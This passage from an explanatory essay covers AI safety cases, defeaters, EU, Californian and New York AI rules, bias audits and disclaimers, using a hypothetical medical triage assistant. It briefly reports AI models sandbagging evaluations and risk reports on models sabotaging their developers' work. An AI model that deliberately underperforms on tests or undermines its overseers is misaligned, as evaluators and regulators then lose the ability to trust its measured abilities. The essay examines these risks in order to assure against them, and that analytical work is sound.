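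3. It replaces each of these with exercises that the developer can run, and sets the score at which the model would lift that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. It reports the model's scores, with evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

Goemans and colleagues record assumptions as side-claims and state which ones they leave without evidence. One of these, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, is true by definition. Another, that a misleadingly low score can come only from weak elicitation or sandbagging, could be false. They also include claims they mark as out of scope, such as the one about biological weapons, so readers can see what a full case would still need.

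The template is now partly out of date. It described the models of 2024 as very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but Apollo Research caught GPT-5 sandbagging in 2025. UK AISI's later hacking results would also make inability hard to argue for the most advanced models. Because the template states its assumptions separately, a reader can find the ones that no longer hold. The response plan also wouldn't work for A, since nobody can take an open-weight model offline after other people have downloaded it.

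Anthropic's risk reports are arguments about actual models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) limited most of the evidence to what it knew by 20 August that year, and explained why it had redacted some passages and who had seen them in full.

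Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) presents its sabotage case as numbered claims. The claim about prior expectations draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned model. A separate claim covers the tests of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, similarly separates "background expectations" from evidence about training and capabilities. Readers can distinguish what Anthropic expected from what it measured. Experience with earlier models supports a claim about a new one only as far as the two are alike, so this part of the case has the same weakness as C's use of E's result.

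By August 2026 the risk report had grown to 186 pages. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk and sets out misalignment more formally than the other two. But an argument with numbered claims can still be unsound. METR found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Writing down how the case could be wrong

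A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail. Goemans and colleagues give a numbered list of them. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model performs badly on. Another is that a developer has strong incentives not to shut down its own product, even if its emergency plan requires it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. C's list might include both:

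| Defeater | Kind | Who can resolve it | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated patients typed clear sentences, and real ones may not | Undercutting | C and the hospital | Run a pilot in which a nurse also sees every patient |
| In the pilot, the assistant sent a man with crushing chest pain to the waiting room | Rebutting | C | Suspend the claim about urgent patients until C finds and fixes the cause |
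| B's cleaning software may miss nicknames and rare events | Undercutting | B | Reread a sample of transcripts for anything that identifies a patient |
| A nurse may ignore a flag during a busy shift | Undercutting | The hospital | Measure how long nurses take to respond |

C can't resolve the last two itself, so it has to send them to B and the hospital. Likewise, if E learns of a new jailbreak for A's model, it should tell B and C, because they may have based claims on E's earlier result. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of safety cases, where oversight bodies could trace changes between versions.

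Under the method that Barrett and colleagues follow, an unresolved defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. The author must then answer the defeater, accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is small, or change the system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that small doubts can accumulate. For example, ten minor warnings from a software-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

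Some authors report how many defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this as a score of "x out of y" and notes that other researchers have criticised it. "Three out of four resolved" could reassure a reader even if the unresolved defeater were the man with chest pain. C could also improve its score by adding trivial defeaters that are easy to resolve.

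### Do authors just argue for what they want to believe?

C wants to sell the assistant, and a safety case gives C a respectable format for arguing that it should. Barrett and colleagues warn that people may reason towards the answer they want (motivated reasoning) and look for evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). A developer making an inability argument might choose unusually hard test tasks without realising why. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

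Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a badly made safety case. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document written at the end to approve a decision already made. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. On this view, C should have started its list of hazards before it chose B's model, when it could still have picked another supplier.

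Starting early helps, but it doesn't remove C's motive. Barrett and colleagues therefore want challengers whose job is to find flaws, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, then outside it. They compare this to a trial, where a prosecutor argues the other side, so nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial. They also cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

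The comparison holds only if the challenger can see the evidence. An outsider appointed by C can read C's 400 conversations but not B's transcripts, so the most doubtful premise would get the least scrutiny. C should negotiate a challenger's access to those transcripts in its contract with B.

The other common criticism is that numbers give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss work by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found implausible results from every one. In one example, they cut the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to 86%. Several methods also gave a high overall score to a case with 19 strong sub-claims and one very weak one.

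Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods do arithmetic on arguments that nobody should have accepted. In their own method, assessors first reject any case with a step that doesn't follow or a claim they can't believe, then calculate. The calculation also multiplies by the confidence in each side-claim, so a nearly worthless list of hazards would reduce the result to almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can mislead, and cite the managers who trusted risk estimates over their engineers' worries before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. But words can mislead too, as when officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

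This answers most of the objection to the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose its inputs. Barrett and colleagues tried to make that choice more reproducible by asking 50 copies of a small language model to play different experts. The copies estimated a 71% chance, plus or minus 6 points, that new cyber risks would outpace monitoring. The 6 points measure how much the answer varied when the researchers repeated the exercise, so they show how consistent the model is but provide very little evidence about whether it is right.

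C's 0.80 for B's work is also a guess. A more suspicious assessor might choose 0.60, which would put the conclusion between 0.54 and 0.60. Both assessors would attribute most of the doubt to B's transcripts, although they would disagree about whether the hospital should buy the assistant. C should therefore give the hospital its four premises in order of doubt, with the name of whoever chose each number. It should also pay for an audit of B's transcripts before running another 400 simulations.

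## What does the law require, and what happens when a claim overreaches?

No law required C to rank its premises for the hospital; C did so because it is good practice. AI laws require some parties to make some of these statements, but they mostly apply to developers of the largest models. Small firms like B and C mainly face older rules against misleading customers.

### What A must tell the companies downstream

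The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on what a developer must pass on. If the hospital is in Dublin, A is probably the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a general-purpose model is usually one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

Article 53 requires a provider to prepare two sets of documents. The authorities can request the first, which includes the results of the provider's evaluations. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties.

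The European Commission's *Annex XII* also lists minimum contents for the second set, including the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the licence, and the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. Test results are not on the list, so a provider could complete every item without mentioning a refusal rate. A customer could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires seeing how it did in tests. That seems right to us, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

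A probably doesn't have to prepare either set, because Article 53 exempts models under a free and open licence if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. A still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The EU amended the Act this year. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, dated 27 July 2026, shows no change to that article.

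The amendments matter more to C. The Act lists software that sorts emergency patients as high-risk, and this probably covers the assistant. C will have to give the hospital instructions that state the assistant's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. C will also need a written agreement with B about the information B must supply. The amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same date for the duty of some deployers, which may include the hospital, to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

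### When does B become a provider?

B would take over A's duties only if it changed the model substantially. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an indicative threshold is that a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

B is nowhere near that. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose A's model has 8 billion parameters and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

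6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If B's 6,200 transcripts average 2,000 tokens and B trains on them three times, B uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. It could repeat its fine-tuning more than 100,000 times before reaching the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines set fallback thresholds for when a company can't know or estimate the original figure. For a model like A's, the fallback is a third of 10²³, about 18,000 times what B used.

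Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. Hsiung and colleagues found that even a little harmless fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's refusals. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute isn't the only possible trigger, since the criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It also notes that the guidelines don't settle whether a company's successive modifications count together.

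Even a company that does cross the threshold has to document only its modification, meaning the changes it made and the new training data it used. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* traces this limit to Recital 109 of the Act. The Commission defends it as a way to let firms build on existing models without excessive burdens. There is also a practical reason, which is that B can't document training data it has never seen. (If A's model carried systemic risk, B would take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk as well.)

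The limit works for records but not for behaviour, because a description of the modification may leave out its effect on refusals. In our example, A is exempt and B is below the threshold, so until the high-risk rules apply, C has no right under the Act to any documentation from either of them and has to get what it needs by contract.

### Evidence from a "similarly safe" model

EU rules let a developer use evidence about one model for another in some cases. Providers of systemic-risk models can voluntarily follow the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model, but not if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question.

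The developer first needs a suitable reference model. Either it went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment and the Commission's AI Office has received the report. The developer must also know the reference model well, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

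1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in architecture, tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably foresee materially raising the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

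The developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives a smaller one similar safeguards, it need not make the safety case for the smaller one from scratch. This shortcut is reasonable when the danger comes from capability, since a model that knows less about viruses is less help to someone making a weapon. It would make no sense for C, because an assistant that knows less medicine than a safe one is more dangerous to patients.

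The third condition is the weakest, because a developer that hasn't tested the new model's refusals won't know whether they differ. The words "reasonably foreseen" partly close this gap, since a developer could hardly call weaker refusals unforeseeable after the published experiments on fine-tuning. The first route to reference status is also lenient, because an older model can qualify without ever having gone through the Code's assessment.

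Under the exemption, signatories also don't have to publish a summary of their report on a similarly safe model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the chapter. Under the same text, comparisons are between single versions, so a developer can't treat a whole product line as safe because one model in it was. A developer that uses this route should tell its customers: "Outside evaluators tested model X. We judged model Y similarly safe based on benchmark scores, and no outside evaluator has tested it."

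Signatories can also do without outside evaluators if they look for qualified ones and fail to find any. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Can the EU check what providers tell it?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel where downstream companies can report problems.

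Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that providers don't have to disclose that they chose, for example, what "safe" means or when to stop testing.

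For companies that signed the Code, that second complaint goes a little too far. They must justify their criteria for acceptable risk in a framework that the AI Office sees unredacted, and record their key decisions in case it asks. But Martino Lena is right about other readers. A hospital can't demand these records, and the public version of the framework may leave out commercially sensitive parts.

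### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

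SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can comply by stating that none were involved.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer would probably break this rule if it wrote "independent experts confirmed that our model poses no catastrophic risk" when the experts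 had tested only the model's knowledge of chemistry. It could hardly claim that the statement was reasonable, since it had the experts' report.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that bring it close to California's law. Early drafts of both bills would have required annual outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
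|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Outside evaluators | Signatories must use them, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used them | Disclosure, as in California |
| False statements | Fines for misleading the Commission | Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The attorney general can sue over false statements |
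| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Penalties available from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California can also fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had failed to do something it only said it might consider.

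None of this is likely to apply to A, B or C. Chae and colleagues say the same of open-weight models in general, because the European and Californian rules on disclosing safety risks mainly apply above thresholds that most such models don't meet.

### Auditors by 31 December

Several of the largest American companies also made voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (described by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

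The deadlines don't determine what the auditors will examine. Auditors could test models, inspect records, or only confirm that each company has a safety team. The deadlines also require the companies to choose auditors before they know the standards those auditors might apply. An early report could resemble an accountant's Type 1 report, which covers only the design of the controls. Until the companies publish the terms of the audits, a customer would learn very little from seeing "externally audited" on one of their websites.

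### "Zero gender or racial bias"

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against exaggerated AI claims without an AI-specific law, because it already has authority over deceptive business practices. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software for home security systems. The company had advertised that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and that it was trained on millions of faces.

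The FTC's complaint alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and then made altered copies of those images. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST, whose independent tests contradicted the company's advertising. The error rates varied with sex and region of birth, and IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the hundred most accurate.

IntelliVision settled, and the order became final in January 2025. The company may not misrepresent the software's accuracy or its performance for different groups of people. It may make claims about these only if competent and reliable testing supports them, and it must keep records of the tests, including their dates, methods, results and the number of people in the images. Many of the same facts belong in a scope statement.

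In a concurring statement, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that "bias" can mean something other than different error rates for different groups, and that IntelliVision could have specified another meaning. Because it didn't, he reasoned, it had to be able to support its claim under every reasonable meaning that consumers might give the word. By that standard, C would have to support the claim in its original brochure under every reasonable meaning of "safety", including patient safety.

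### HireVue's audit

A company can also overreach with an accurate quotation. HireVue, which sells software that interviews and scores job applicants, hired the auditor O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). In January 2021, HireVue announced the result, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

ORCAA had examined only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler (2021), then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* that it didn't support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments. The audit had not examined the products that had drawn the most criticism, which analysed applicants' faces or predicted their job performance. HireVue announced in the same statement that it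 was dropping facial analysis, so a reader could easily have assumed that the audit had covered it.

HireVue's announcement did mention early-career candidates. But the quoted sentence is about "the HireVue assessments", and people who repeat a quotation rarely repeat the paragraph around it. An auditor can prevent much of this by putting the scope inside the sentence the client is most likely to quote. "The early-career assessments we examined work as advertised" would have been harder to misuse.

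### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a narrowly defined audit. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The auditor mainly has to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 200 men and 60 of 300 women. The selection rates are 25% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest rate:

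0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, with a justification.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.80, or 0.40, and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor doesn't have to examine age or disability, or whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would therefore do very well in the audit, with impact ratios close to 1.

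The figures may not come from the employer's own applicants either. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data, and an auditor can use test data if there isn't enough historical data. So the claim "This tool has passed a New York City bias audit" leaves unclear whose applicants the audit covered. It is also wrong, because the audit isn't something a tool can pass.

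In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

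Still, the narrow definition has the advantage that two employers' impact ratios mean the same thing, which isn't true of the results of most AI audits. The problem is the name "bias audit", which suggests a broader examination than a set of ratios.

### Who may rely on an audit statement?

Suppose E had been careless, and A's model had really refused only 300 of the 500 requests. Whether the hospital could recover its losses from E depends on the country, but courts have generally been reluctant to hold an author liable to every reader.

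The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, from 1931. Accountants had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent company, and a lender that trusted the certificate lost its money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence, though it left open a claim for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indefinite time to an indeterminate class". Many American courts now allow negligence claims from a limited group of people if the author knew the information was meant for them.

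On that approach the hospital would have a weak claim against E, which wrote for engineers and had never heard of the assistant, and a much stronger one against C, which wrote its report for this hospital and this desk. The claim against E would be stronger if E agreed to let C show E's report to hospitals, because E would then know who was relying on the report and why. An evaluator should therefore name its intended readers in the report, and think carefully before letting a customer use its name in a brochure.

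Badges carry a similar risk. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, even though it had neither made nor sold the shoes. The publisher had endorsed them for its own profit and encouraged people to rely on that endorsement when buying.

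Patients are even further from the auditor than the hospital is. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Most patients with an implant had presumably assumed that someone had checked what was inside. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that medical device certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices, but must act on evidence that a device may not comply. It left the question of compensation to national courts.

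### Do disclaimers inform readers or protect authors?

Authors use the word "disclaimer" for both limits on scope and limits on liability. "We tested only in English" is a limit on scope, and a hospital can act on it by sending Spanish-speaking patients straight to a nurse. "We accept no responsibility to anyone who relies on this report" allocates losses, but it gives the hospital no information it can use to run its intake desk differently. One way to tell them apart is that a limit on scope depends on what work the author did, while a limit on liability could appear in any report.

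Accountancy bodies in Britain have disagreed about whether audit reports should disclaim responsibility to outsiders. After a Scottish court allowed a bank to pursue a claim against a borrower's auditors in 2002, ICAEW recommended that audit reports include a paragraph denying responsibility to anyone but the company's shareholders as a body. ACCA discouraged such paragraphs because it thought they would devalue the audit. Both had a point, since the auditors had not agreed to advise banks, but readers learn nothing about a particular company from a denial that appears in every report.

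Such denials sometimes work. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favourable credit reference "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that these words protected it even if it had been negligent. But in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the Lords held that a surveyor could not reasonably rely on a disclaimer the buyer had signed. He had missed an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof of her modest house. She had paid for the survey through her lender. The Lords ruled against him partly because he knew that buyers of such houses seldom commissioned a second survey.

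A hospital manager who can't test an AI model is in some ways more like the house buyer than the bank's customer, so C would be unwise to rely on a general denial. Still, a court would probably expect a hospital to take more advice than a family does.

A precise limit on scope also protects its author. If C states clearly that it tested only in English, the hospital can't easily claim that C misled it about Spanish. C therefore has a reason to give the hospital accurate information, as it should under a good rule. An evaluator could abuse this protection by making a bold claim and hiding the limit elsewhere, but under the FTC's approach to advertising, small print can't correct a misleading headline. If C's website promised "any language" and page 14 of its report excluded everything except English, the exclusion would mostly show that C knew the promise was false.

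A report can also state so many precise limits that nobody reads them. The manager learns very little from an alphabetical list of 60 untested properties, even if it is complete. C should put the few untested properties that would change the hospital's decision next to the result, and the rest in an annex. This will not close the expectation gap, but C can avoid widening it.

Conditions of use may also not be legally binding. In its card, B tells users not to use the model for diagnosis, but Chae and colleagues doubt that such restrictions are enforceable unless they are part of a binding licence. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link, and the common open-source licences grant rights so broad that they leave little room for restrictions. B should therefore put its conditions in its contract with C, and C should put the requirement for a nurse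 in its contract with the hospital. C could also program the assistant to stop taking patients at 11 p.m., so that the condition holds even if everyone forgets the contract.
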